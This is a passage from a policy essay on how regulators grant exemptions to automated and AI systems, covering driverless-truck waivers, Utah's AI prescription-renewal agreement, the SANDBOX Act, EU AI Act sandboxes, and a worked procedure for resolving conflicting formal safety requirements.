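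The Trump administration at first defended the refusal. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) reported that the Senate confirmed a new head of the agency in early October 2025 and that Aurora got a temporary waiver a week later. Aurora's *An Update on Warning Beacons* (2025) announced the approval on 9 October. Aurora then moved to dismiss its lawsuit, so the court had no need to decide whether the refusal had been reasonable.

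The waiver was far narrower than the original request, covering a single company for a short time, and that could justify a different decision on the same evidence. Still, the timing suggests that the change of leadership mattered at least as much as the data on beacons.

It was also an awkward use of the waiver power. The U.S. Code's *Waivers, exemptions, and pilot programs* (49 U.S.C. 31315) limits a trucking waiver to three months and to "nonemergency and unique events", and requires that the waiver be likely to achieve at least the level of safety that would exist without it. Trucks routinely stop at the roadside, so it is hard to see what was unique. Yet FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026) gave Aurora relief again from 10 July to 9 October 2026, a year after the first approval. Successive short waivers can amount to a long exemption without the public notice that a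 long exemption requires.

Aurora has also applied for a new five-year exemption that other carriers with automated trucks could use. FMCSA requested public comments on the application in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*. Seeking public comment is a much better procedure for permanently changing how trucks warn other drivers.

In September 2023 the FAA allowed Zipline to deliver packages around Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas, with drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Operators usually post human observers along the route to keep such drones away from other aircraft. Zipline's drones instead detect approaching aircraft with microphones and move out of the way. Nuro could leave out its mirrors because no driver needed them, but Zipline's drones still had to avoid other aircraft, so the FAA had to judge whether the microphone system could replace the observers.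 Most exemptions for more capable AI would probably require this harder kind of judgment. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, which would reduce the need for individual exemptions.

### Medical AI in Utah and at the FDA

In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies. An agreement can reduce the fines for breaking a state rule, give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty, and set other terms for a trial. The office negotiates each agreement separately, so the conditions can fit the product, but a competitor cannot easily predict what terms it would get.

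The boldest of these agreements, announced in January 2026, is with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval in each case. The agreement covers about 190 common medicines for patients who already take them, and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may act alone in that class, and the company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

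The staged review is a good idea, but 250 cases is a small sample. If the doctors found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (3/250, by the same formula as for vehicle accidents), or 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. Utah would need to keep sampling to establish a much lower rate.

Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its system agreed with doctors on treatment in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is encouraging, but urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions, and agreement with a doctor does not prove the patient did well. The fairest comparison would include patients who run out of medicine because they cannot get an appointment. Many people stop taking drugs for chronic conditions, so a system with a small error rate could still improve their health overall.

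Utah can relax only its own law. The FDA could still decide that software of this kind is a medical device and needs federal approval. An AI developer with a state exemption may therefore still be subject to federal rules.

The FDA has relied on enforcement discretion. In December 2025 it announced a pilot called TEMPO for digital devices that help to treat chronic conditions, including heart disease and depression. It planned to let up to ten manufacturers in each of four areas of medicine supply a device without first getting the usual authorisation, if they collected data on patient outcomes and shared it with the agency. In January 2026 the FDA also revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises doctors, widening the range of products that it does not intend to regulate as devices.

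The FDA's pilot resembles an exemption, since companies apply and accept conditions in advance. But the rule still binds them, and the FDA can decide to enforce it without revoking anything. A patient group that objected would have to overcome the presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney* that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. An investigational device exemption, with its review board and informed consent, would usually give patients more protection. The FDA's approach is easier to defend for a device that would only fail to help if it malfunctioned than for one that changes a patient's dose.

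### The SANDBOX Act

A regulatory sandbox is a programme that lets companies test a product under relaxed rules and official supervision. On 10 September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (S. 2750) in the U.S. Senate to create one for AI. The bill would put the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in charge. A company could ask for a waiver or modification of almost any federal regulation or guidance to test an AI product or offer it to consumers for a limited time.

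The company would send its application to the director, who would pass it within 14 days to each agency whose rules it affected. Each agency would have 90 days to decide and could ask for one 30-day extension. If an agency did not answer in time, the director would presume that the agency had no objection and could proceed. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the director, who would have 60 days to decide whether the company had dealt with the agency's concerns. The director could then approve the application despite the agency's refusal.

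Under the bill, the agency would ask whether the plan's likely benefits outweigh its risks to health, safety and property and its risk of unfair trading. The plan would not have to be as safe as the rule it replaces. The listed benefits include new jobs, the development of AI and the "operational efficiency" of the applicant's own business. A company could therefore argue that its savings justify a danger to other people, although the agency would not have to agree. The FAA, by contrast, looks for a benefit to the public as a whole.

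The argument for weighing benefits is reasonable. Many federal rules have nothing to do with safety, so a test of equal safety would be meaningless for them. Even for safety rules, that test can block a product that adds a small risk but saves many lives in some other way. Doctors accept that trade when they prescribe drugs with side effects. But the patient who bears a drug's risk usually gets its benefit too, whereas the bill has no rule about who bears the risk. Adding a maximum risk for each group of people would answer much of this objection while keeping the comparison of risks and benefits.

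The definition of risk could also exclude unlikely disasters, which may be the most important risks to consider for advanced AI. A "health and safety risk" is one that is "likely to cause" injury, death or a substantial effect on someone's health. If an AI system had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a thousand people, a company could argue that this does not count because the system is not likely to kill anyone, although an agency could interpret the phrase more broadly.

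Supporters of treating an agency's silence as approval can point to Nuro, which waited almost 16 months for permission to leave mirrors off its vehicles. A deadline forces an agency to answer, and a small company may not survive a long delay. But an agency with too few engineers would be most likely to miss the deadline on complicated applications, which most need a careful answer. The bill would also require an agency that denies a waiver to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and why the agency could not approve part of the request. Treating silence as refusal, and giving applicants a right to a prompt court decision, would put similar pressure on the agency without approving anything unexamined.

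The bill would require the director to take public comments on the criteria for reviewing applications before publishing those criteria, but it does not require comments on each application. The agency would seek the views of the private sector and technical experts, but the people exposed to a product might not learn of it until the company disclosed the waiver on a website. The company would have to do so before offering the product to consumers. By contrast, under section 30113, anyone could object to Zoox's application in time to influence the decision.

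The bill names four actions that count as final for judicial review: the agency's record of its decision, the grant of a renewal, the director's failure to supply the written agreement that puts a waiver into effect, and a revocation. The list does not include the director's decision to overrule an agency or a waiver that goes through because the agency did not respond. In the latter case, there may be no record of reasons for a court to examine.

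Courts may still be able to review an override. The bill does not say that the four actions it lists are the only reviewable ones, and a challenger could argue that an override is a final decision under the ordinary law. The government would probably answer that Congress left overrides off the list on purpose. Because the override is the most controversial power in the bill, Congress would do better to settle the point in the text than to leave it to years of litigation.

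The director could also file applications without waiting for a company to ask. If an agency refused one, the director would prepare a statement answering its objections and then decide whether that statement was good enough. Any company could then apply to use the resulting waiver. This comes close to amending a regulation for the whole AI industry without notice and comment on the change.

One advantage of a central decision-maker is that the director could end a deadlock between two agencies with contradictory rules, if each refused to relax its own and waited for the other to give way. But the programme's official purpose is to encourage AI products, jobs and innovation, so the director would not be a neutral arbiter between a developer and a safety agency.

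A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was violating its agreement and could not fix the violation. Anyone who wanted the waiver to end would therefore have to show that one of these exceptions applied. PHMSA's history of renewing permits without a proper safety evaluation suggests that few waivers would end early.

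The company would have to report any harmful incident within 72 hours. But the bill gives the director express power to revoke a waiver only if the company breaks its agreement and has had at least 30 days to correct the problem. If a company kept to its agreement and its product still proved dangerous, the director would have no clear power to stop it during the two-year term. NHTSA, by contrast, can halt every Zoox vehicle at once. A careful director could write a similar power into each agreement, but that power should not depend on the director choosing to include it.

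The bill leaves consumers free to sue for damages, which gives companies some reason to be careful. This protection works best for ordinary injuries and badly for disasters whose damages exceed the company's assets or harm that nobody can trace to a particular system.

Each year the director would also send Congress a list of the regulations that companies had safely done without, and Congress could use a fast procedure to repeal or amend them. This would put ACUS's advice about routine exemptions into practice. However, the procedure would mostly reduce regulation. An experiment that caused harm would appear in a separate annual report but would not lead to a fast vote on a stricter rule.

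The U.S. Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day he introduced it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and a supporter would then have to introduce it again.

### Financial regulators and the European Union

The CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about digital assets, includes a clause on "AI Innovation Labs" at the financial regulators. A bank or other supervised firm could propose to test an AI product and offer an alternative way to comply with the rules it wanted relief from. This is closer to the older exemptions than the SANDBOX Act, because the firm must explain how it would serve the purpose of a rule, and the agency that knows the rule decides. The clause would apply only to finance, where failed experiments more often cause financial losses than deaths.

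The European Union's AI Act provides two kinds of relief, one of which is the regulatory sandbox. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. The original deadline was August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it by a year. A company in a sandbox agrees a plan with the authorities and develops or tests its system under their supervision. If the company follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaking the Act.

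The company remains liable for any harm it causes, and the authorities can suspend the test if they find a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. The Act's requirements still apply, so the protection from fines is closer to enforcement discretion than to an exemption. It could not resolve a contradiction between two requirements, but the supervised test might reveal the contradiction before the product reached the market.

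The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in policing or critical infrastructure, to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 46, a national authority can allow a system into use before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of human life and health, the environment or key industrial assets. The permission lasts only while the assessment continues.

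The authority may grant the exemption only if it concludes that the system meets the substantive requirements. Article 46 therefore lets a developer finish the paperwork later, but the safety rules still apply. In guaranteed safe AI, the equivalent would be letting a system run before the verifier had finished, without relaxing the specification. A system with contradictory requirements could never qualify, because it could not meet all of them.

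In urgent cases, the police and civil protection authorities can use a system first and ask for permission during or soon after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard everything it produced. This requirement is a strong deterrent when the system produces a list of suspects, but it cannot undo an action the system has already taken.

The same agreement of May 2026 postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, so Article 46 will have little effect before then. The delay gives the authorities time to decide in advance what evidence they would accept in an emergency.

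## How a regulator would decide a conflict between formal AI requirements

No regulator today has a procedure for deciding which of several contradictory requirements an AI system may break, but agencies already carry out most parts of one. The full procedure would have six steps. We apply them to the shuttle, which must stop within 4 seconds of a fault (R1), brake no harder than 2 m/s² with standing passengers (R2) and travel at 12 m/s or more on the fast road (R3). We first assume that one regulator has authority over all three requirements.

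### Step 1: find the conflict and list the ways out

If a verifier fails to prove that a shuttle is safe, the requirements may still be consistent, because a better shuttle might pass. To establish a conflict, the developer has to show that no shuttle could pass. This requires a solver, a program that searches for a design meeting a list of mathematical conditions and can sometimes prove that none exists.

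Once the solver has proved that nobody can meet the whole list, deletion filtering can find a minimal conflict set. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) uses this method to correct problems that a language model has translated into formal constraints. The program takes out each requirement in turn and puts it back only if the remaining ones no longer conflict. Suppose the shuttle also has to keep its doors shut while moving (R4). Taking out R1, R2 or R3 ends the conflict, so each goes back. Taking out R4 does not end it, so R4 stays out, and R1, R2 and R3 are the minimal conflict set.

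The method needs one test per requirement, so a specification with 1,000 requirements needs 1,000 tests, and each could be slow if the world model is complicated. *From Errors to Proofs* interprets the result as meaning either that one of the listed constraints mistranslates the original problem or that the problem has no solution. A regulator should ask the people who wrote R1, R2 and R3 which is true of their requirements before going any further.

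There may be more than one conflict. Suppose the route has a long tunnel and R5 forbids the shuttle to stop in it. After a fault in the tunnel, R5 contradicts R1. An operator who looked at one conflict at a time might give up R2 and then R5, although removing R1 would have settled both. Computer scientists use the term "correction set" for a group of requirements whose removal ends every conflict. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026), which repairs contradictory results from statistical tests, gives the rule for finding the minimal ones. Each must include at least one member of every minimal conflict set, and dropping any requirement from it must leave some conflict set with no member included. With the tunnel, the minimal correction sets are R1 alone, R2 with R5, and R3 with R5. Without the tunnel, they are R1, R2 and R3, each on its own.

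A specification can also become contradictory after the system is in use. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) deals with specifications that guarantee certain behaviour as long as assumptions about the environment hold. When events prove an assumption false, the basic procedure drops it. If no system can then keep all the guarantees, the procedure removes a minimal set of them. If the shuttle's designers had assumed that no passenger would stand while it was on the fast road, the conflict with R2 would have appeared only when someone first stood up there.

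If the software picks the smallest relaxation, its choice depends on how the changes are measured. In the units used so far, R2 needs the smallest change, 1 m/s², against 2 seconds for R1 and 4 m/s for R3. In percentages, R3 needs the smallest, because it falls by a third while each of the others rises by half. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of how language models reason about preferences, avoids this problem by counting edits, but acknowledges that the count does not put changes in things like rent and time on a common scale. For the shuttle, relaxing any one of the three requirements counts as one edit, so the count cannot be used to choose between them.

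*Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026) has a more modest aim, which suits a regulator better. It scores possible repairs on three conflicting measures and returns a list of Pareto-optimal repairs instead of a single winner. A repair is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The software can eliminate the other repairs, but someone with authority then has to choose from the list.

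### Step 2: disclose every relaxation

The operator would probably prefer to be excused from R2, because it could then keep its timetable and pay for little more than some handholds. Relaxing R3 would slow the service and might lose passengers. The petition should still set out the whole minimal conflict set, the author of each requirement, the part of the world model on which the conflict depends, and every minimal correction set. The operator can say which correction set it prefers and what each would cost.

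It should also cover options that weaken several requirements a little. It should list the design changes that would end the conflict, such as a seat for everyone, and give the reasons for rejecting them.

The petition need not reveal much about the system. Whether the requirements conflict depends only on the requirements and the world model, so a developer can publish the proof without publishing its software. The regulator's staff can also check the conflict independently if they have a proof that the three requirements cannot all be met and three example shuttles that each meet two of them.

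An operator could abuse the procedure by writing a target such as "every trip takes less than ten minutes" into the specification as a safety requirement, then asking to be excused from a real safety requirement that conflicts with it. Only requirements that the regulator has adopted should therefore count towards a conflict. If an operator's own target conflicts with one of them, the adopted requirement should take priority without a petition.

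### Step 3: decide whether the rule or the case is unusual

The arithmetic of R1, R2 and R3 applies to every manufacturer's shuttle, which suggests correcting the specification, as ACUS advises when an agency keeps granting the same exemption. But the conflict also depends on circumstances, which the solver can identify by applying the same deletion method to the facts in the world model. R2 has no effect if nobody stands, and R3 doesn't apply on slower roads, so the conflict is limited to services that carry standing passengers on fast roads.

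The regulator then has to find out how many such routes there are. If twenty operators run them, revising the rule would be better than granting twenty exemptions. If there is only one in the country, an exemption makes more sense. For numbers in between, the regulator could grant a short-term exemption and start revising the rule at the same time, which gives the first operator an answer without settling the matter for the rest. Suppose the shuttle's route is the only one so far.

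Conflicts that affect many regulated parties, rather than just one, may be more common for AI systems than for trucks or mines. Many developers build similar systems, and if they all have to meet one published specification, they will find the same contradictions.

### Step 4: ask the people whom each requirement protects

The regulator publishes the petition and writes directly to the people who drafted the three requirements. It asks each of them what their requirement was for and how much harm each relaxation would do.

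If the engineers reply that 5 seconds would have been enough and that they chose 4 to leave a margin, the regulator could excuse a smaller breach of R2.

Some people have no author to speak for them. A cyclist in front of the shuttle benefits from R1 but probably doesn't work for the manufacturer or belong to the passengers' group. With a widely used AI system, most of the public might be unrepresented. The regulator could appoint someone to argue for the purpose of each requirement, much as a court appoints a lawyer for a child.

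### Step 5: compare the relaxations without a compliant system

The precedents become harder to apply here, because no shuttle obeys all three requirements and could serve as the baseline. The regulator's choice of a substitute can decide the case. This table gives invented figures for injuries per million trips, after the operator has added whatever safeguards it can.

| Requirement that gives way | Collisions ahead | Falls on board | Collisions from behind | Total |
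|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (stops in 6 seconds) | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| R2 (brakes at 3 m/s²) | 4 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| R3 (travels at 8 m/s) | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |

The regulator could set the baseline for each rule's protection separately. The shuttles that obey R1 injure at most 4 people in collisions ahead, those that obey R2 injure at most 4 in falls, and those that obey R3 injure at most 3 in collisions from behind. A substitute would have to match all of these figures, and none of the three shuttles does. An advantage of this baseline is that nobody is sacrificed for anybody else. But the figures add up to 11, which is lower than any of the three shuttles' totals, so the regulator would be rejecting all three for missing a standard that nobody can build a shuttle to meet.

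The best achievable overall risk can at least be calculated. It is 12 injuries, so the regulator would relax R3 and the shuttle would travel slowly. But nine of those injuries result from rear-end collisions, and many are to people in other vehicles who don't benefit from the service. The total also treats injuries from falls and collisions as equally bad. If an injury in a collision counts double, the hard-braking shuttle scores 21 and the slow one 22, so the regulator would relax R2 instead.

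The regulator could also compare each shuttle with having no shuttle, in which case people would travel by other means. Suppose that private cars cause 25 injuries per million trips and ordinary buses cause 10. If 60% of the passengers would otherwise drive and the rest would take the bus, the rate without the shuttle is 19, and all three shuttles improve on it. None would if everyone would otherwise take the bus. The regulator can use this baseline to decide whether to run a shuttle, but not to choose among the three when all of them pass. The hard-braking shuttle passes as long as more than about 27% of its passengers would otherwise drive.

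Some engineers already automate part of this comparison. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) describes a controller for self-driving cars whose rules can conflict. The controller strictly enforces some rules and allows others to be broken. It first finds the manoeuvre that breaks these other rules least in total, then evaluates somewhat larger breaches and compares the predicted risks to each person and vehicle nearby.

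In one example, the car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle comes up fast behind it. Edging into the emergency lane would break the rules least, but the car does better to accelerate further into the lane. This breaks the lane rule more but gets the car out of the way sooner. Since the smallest breach can do more harm than a larger one, a regulator has good reason to compare the injuries that would result from each relaxation rather than the size of the relaxations.

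The method still contains value judgments. It multiplies the chance of a collision by its severity and by a vulnerability score, which is about 0.91 for a pedestrian and 0.30 for an ambulance. A collision with the pedestrian therefore counts about three times as much as an equally likely and equally severe collision with the ambulance. Among the Pareto-optimal manoeuvres, the controller picks the one closest to what it would otherwise have done. This rule is convenient for engineers, but it isn't a safety argument, and a regulator would need to give a better reason for its choice.

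Wu and Lyu also explain why stopping is not always safe. A controller that finds no permitted manoeuvre may freeze, and they cite news reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. Refusing to deploy a system can also harm people. With an AI system that might cause a disaster, however, the regulator should probably refuse every relaxation if doing without the system is safer than all of them.

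No single baseline is good enough, but the regulator can combine them. For the shuttle, it could set a ceiling for each hazard at twice the separate figure, which allows 8 injuries in collisions ahead, 8 in falls and 6 in collisions from behind. It would then choose the lowest total among the shuttles that stay under every ceiling and are safer than no shuttle. Relaxing R1 fails on collisions ahead, and relaxing R3 fails on collisions from behind. Relaxing R2 passes, and its total of 14 is below 19, so the regulator would relax R2.

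That result depends heavily on the ceilings. If the regulator had set them at three times the separate figures, all three shuttles would have passed and the slow one would have won. The regulator should therefore set the ceilings before it sees the estimates, preferably after public comment.

These estimates are also uncertain. If hard braking caused 9 falls instead of 7, the hard-braking shuttle would exceed its ceiling too, and no shuttle would pass. The regulator should publish how far each estimate could move before the decision changed. It should also ask for estimates for a few of the mixtures, such as a shuttle that travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s², since the best design may lie between the three in the table. To keep the example short, we assume that the mixtures turn out worse.

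### Step 6: turn the conditions into requirements and verify again

The regulator now replaces R2 with a narrower requirement. With standing passengers on board, the shuttle may brake at up to 3 m/s² after a fault and at up to 2 m/s² otherwise. The exemption covers one named road and lasts two years.

The verifier then checks the amended specification, including details that the comparison left out. Suppose the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. Stopping from 12 m/s at 3 m/s² then takes 4.2 seconds, which breaks R1. Raising the limit to 3.2 m/s² reduces the time to 3.95 seconds. But the regulator compared injuries at 3 m/s², so it has to estimate the falls again and check that they stay under the ceiling. *From Errors to Proofs* re-solves the problem after every repair and stops after three rounds. A regulator could do the same, and send the specification back to its drafters if the third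 repair failed.

The expiry date also needs care, because the old R2 could return while a shuttle is still on the fast road. The amended specification should therefore include a fallback that a shuttle can always follow: after the last day, no trip may start on the fast road with standing passengers.

Other conditions apply to people, so a proof cannot cover them. The operator has to maintain the handholds and report every fall. Ten shuttles each making 40 trips a day would make 146,000 trips a year, with about one fall if the rate were 7 per million trips. Ten falls in a year would show that the estimate was badly wrong, but a year's record could not distinguish a rate of 7 per million from 8 per million. Reports of near-falls would give the regulator more data.

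### When the requirements belong to different agencies

Often, no single regulator will have authority over all the conflicting requirements. A transit agency might be responsible for R2 and a road agency for R3. A privacy regulator might require a medical AI system to delete patients' records after 30 days, while a safety regulator requires it to keep them for five years. Neither regulator could waive the other's requirement.

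American transport agencies have a procedure for sharing such decisions, at least within one set of rules. PHMSA's *Standard Operating Procedures for the Coordination of Special Permits with Modal Administrations* (2009) covers dangerous-goods permits that affect aircraft, trucks, railways or ships. For a permit specific to one kind of transport, PHMSA sends its safety evaluation and a draft permit to the responsible agency (the FAA, the motor carrier agency, the Federal Railroad Administration or the Coast Guard).

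That agency reviews the draft in writing. If it does not concur, it must give "specific and detailed safety justifications". If it recommends restrictions that are needed for equal safety, PHMSA includes them in the permit. If it recommends refusal and the two agencies cannot agree, PHMSA "may deny" the application but does not have to. In an emergency that threatens life, PHMSA can act alone if there is no time to consult.

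This would suit an AI regulator that wanted advice from specialists in medicine or aviation. The duty to justify an objection is particularly useful because it gives the petitioner and the courts reasons to examine. But the procedures set no deadline beyond asking for a "timely" response, so a reluctant agency could stall. They also work partly because PHMSA issues the permits under a single body of regulations. If the road agency had authority over R3 and refused to relax it, the transit agency's final say over R2 would not help an operator whose safest option was to travel slowly.

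### A committee above the agencies

Congress created an arbiter above the agencies to resolve one kind of deadlock. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 prohibited federal projects that would jeopardise a listed species. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court applied that prohibition to the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which threatened a small fish called the snail darter, even though construction was far advanced. Within months Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad" for its power over extinction, and authorised it to exempt projects from the prohibition.

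The committee has seven votes. Six belong to the secretaries of agriculture, the interior and the army, the heads of EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers. Representatives of the affected states share the seventh. An exemption needs five votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the committee must ordinarily find that:

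- the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative;
- its benefits outweigh those of the alternatives;
- it matters to a whole region or to the nation;
- the applicant followed the process and acted in good faith.

The applicant must also not have committed resources irreversibly while its petition was pending, and any exemption must include measures to reduce the harm. Both requirements would be useful for AI. Without the first, a developer could release a model's weights before the arbiter ruled, and the ruling would then have little effect.

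The committee first met in January 1979. It refused to exempt the Tellico Dam but exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, whose builders had already agreed to buy habitat for the whooping crane. Congress then overrode the committee, which had been created to settle the Tellico dispute, and let that dam go ahead. In 1992 the committee voted five to two to exempt 13 of 44 timber sales in Oregon that threatened the northern spotted owl. An appeals court held that the president could not lawfully discuss the case with committee members in private, and the next administration withdrew the request. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2017) counted three other cases that ended before a decision.

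Six cases in almost forty years is not many. The Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee* page explains that agencies resolve most conflicts through planning, consultation and mitigation, and that the committee handles the rest. Grayrocks suggests that the prospect of a hearing may also encourage a settlement, though one case is weak evidence.

On 31 March 2026 the committee exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico under a clause that nobody had used before. Under the Act, the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the secretary of defense finds one necessary for national security, and the secretary had made that finding. All six members present voted for the exemption and said that the law gave them no discretion to vote otherwise, according to E&E News' *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*. In its order, the Endangered Species Committee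 (2026) concluded that the usual application and standards did not apply.

Government fisheries scientists had found that, without precautions, oil and gas activities in the Gulf could jeopardise the survival of Rice's whale, of which an estimated 51 remained. The exemption order states that existing precautions will continue, but the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* says it is unclear how anyone could enforce them under the Endangered Species Act once the activities were exempt.

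It is also doubtful that there was a conflict to resolve. The secretary acknowledged that drilling did not face a halt at the time, and relied on the risk of environmental lawsuits causing one. In a complaint for groups challenging the exemption, Earthjustice argued that Gulf production was at record levels with the protections in place. The secretary could reply that waiting for a court to stop the drilling would be reckless, but that argument supports preparing an exemption in advance more strongly than granting one to every oil and gas operation in the region.

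The parties to the lawsuits are already disputing which court should hear them, as happened at Indian Point. Environmental groups sued in a district court in Washington, and the U.S. government (2026) replied that only the appeals courts can review an exemption. In June a Maryland judge dismissed a related case about the fisheries scientists' analysis, ruling that the exemption had made it moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). The challenges to the exemption itself were still pending then.

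A committee for AI conflicts could keep the ordinary procedure, and its statute could close this gap by barring any exemption until independent staff had confirmed a proof that the requirements cannot all be met together. People can argue over whether a project has a "reasonable and prudent alternative", but two competent teams with the same specification and world model should agree on whether three formulas contradict each other. They could still disagree about the world model, so the committee's hearing should concentrate on that.

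If the committee's only voters were the owners of R1, R2 and R3, any two of them could agree to relax the third's requirement, regardless of the injury figures. The committee would therefore need a majority of members who own none of the requirements in dispute. A supermajority rule like the five votes out of seven also favours refusal. Refusal just keeps a new shuttle in the depot, but if the case involved a medical system that patients already rely on, the committee would need power to issue a temporary order while it decided.

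## Arguments for and against giving a regulator the decision

A regulator, a legislature, a court, a standards body or the developer could decide which requirement gives way. For the most advanced models, the developer usually decides today. Few people have argued about which of them should decide, so most of the named positions below come from the wider dispute over whether governments should vet AI models. As far as we know, the arguments we don't attribute to anyone are new in this context.

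### The case for a regulator

Relaxing one of the shuttle's requirements moves risk from some people to others. If the braking limit (R2) is relaxed, more passengers fall and fewer cyclists get hit. Neither group chose the operator to make that decision. A regulator acts under a statute that elected legislators passed, so it has a better claim than the operator to decide who bears the risk.

A regulator also has to give reasons, which helps to keep its decisions consistent. If it treats a second operator with the same brakes differently, that operator can cite the first decision and challenge the difference in court. The regulator can also monitor an exemption after granting it. It can require handholds, count falls and withdraw the exemption, whereas a legislature or a court usually stops monitoring once it has decided.

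Some recent US government decisions about AI lacked these features. Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes in particular companies without clear rules. In June 2026 the administration shut down public access to Fable 5, then Anthropic's latest model, over security fears. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objected that the public had never seen the criteria and that the whole process took place in private. Later that month OpenAI, under government pressure, released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, OpenAI said that this should not become the long-term default.

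The argument therefore supports giving the decision to a regulator that follows an exemption procedure, not to just any government office. The president's Clean Air Act exemptions, for example, had public authority but almost no record of the reasons for them.

### Objection 1: there may be little binding law to relax

Nobody needs an exemption from a voluntary rule. The table shows the main safety duties, as of December 2026, on developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models).

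| Source | Status | Main duties | Room for exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | No petition procedure, but developers can rewrite their frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | No petition procedure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category |
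| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Give the government early access to models | None needed |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Hire an auditor and adopt internal controls | None needed |

California's law applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, its use of technical standards and its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) limit "catastrophic risk" to foreseeable and material risks of very large harm, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident.

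The law mostly leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. If two commitments in a framework contradict each other, the developer can rewrite one of them, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The developer therefore already resolves such conflicts itself, and the state learns of the decision afterwards.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have needed an arbiter to decide which risks were unreasonable, but later amendments removed it and brought the law close to California's.

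The EU's duties are firmer, since the European Commission can fine a developer that does too little about systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can submit evidence that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. This resembles a petition, but if the Commission agrees, it removes the model from the whole category, so the procedure cannot relax just one duty that conflicts with another.

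The federal order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls the order a textbook case of soft law, with no enforceable penalty for a company that ignores it. President Trump called the September accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it either, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

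The objection is largely correct for frontier models at present, but it fails for vehicles, drones and medical devices, where AI systems already need relief from binding rules. It also understates the government's power. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the federal framework is voluntary in name only, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June, citing Fable and GPT-5.6. If they are right, developers already face requirements they cannot refuse and have no procedure for seeking relief.

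Binding requirements may also follow. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the law firm WilmerHale expects a sharp rise in AI legislation (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026), although Trump has opposed a federal law. Congress would find it easier to write the first binding statute with a power to resolve conflicts than to add that power after developers had run into a conflict.

### Objection 2: regulators lack the expertise and the access

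Trump gave a version of this objection after the September meeting, when he told reporters that frontier models are very complex and very hard for somebody to come and get into. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says in *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* that it would prefer industry standards that emerge from experience and are "shaped by practitioners rather than regulators".

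The federal government has a testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department. But its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the centre's capacity and independence.

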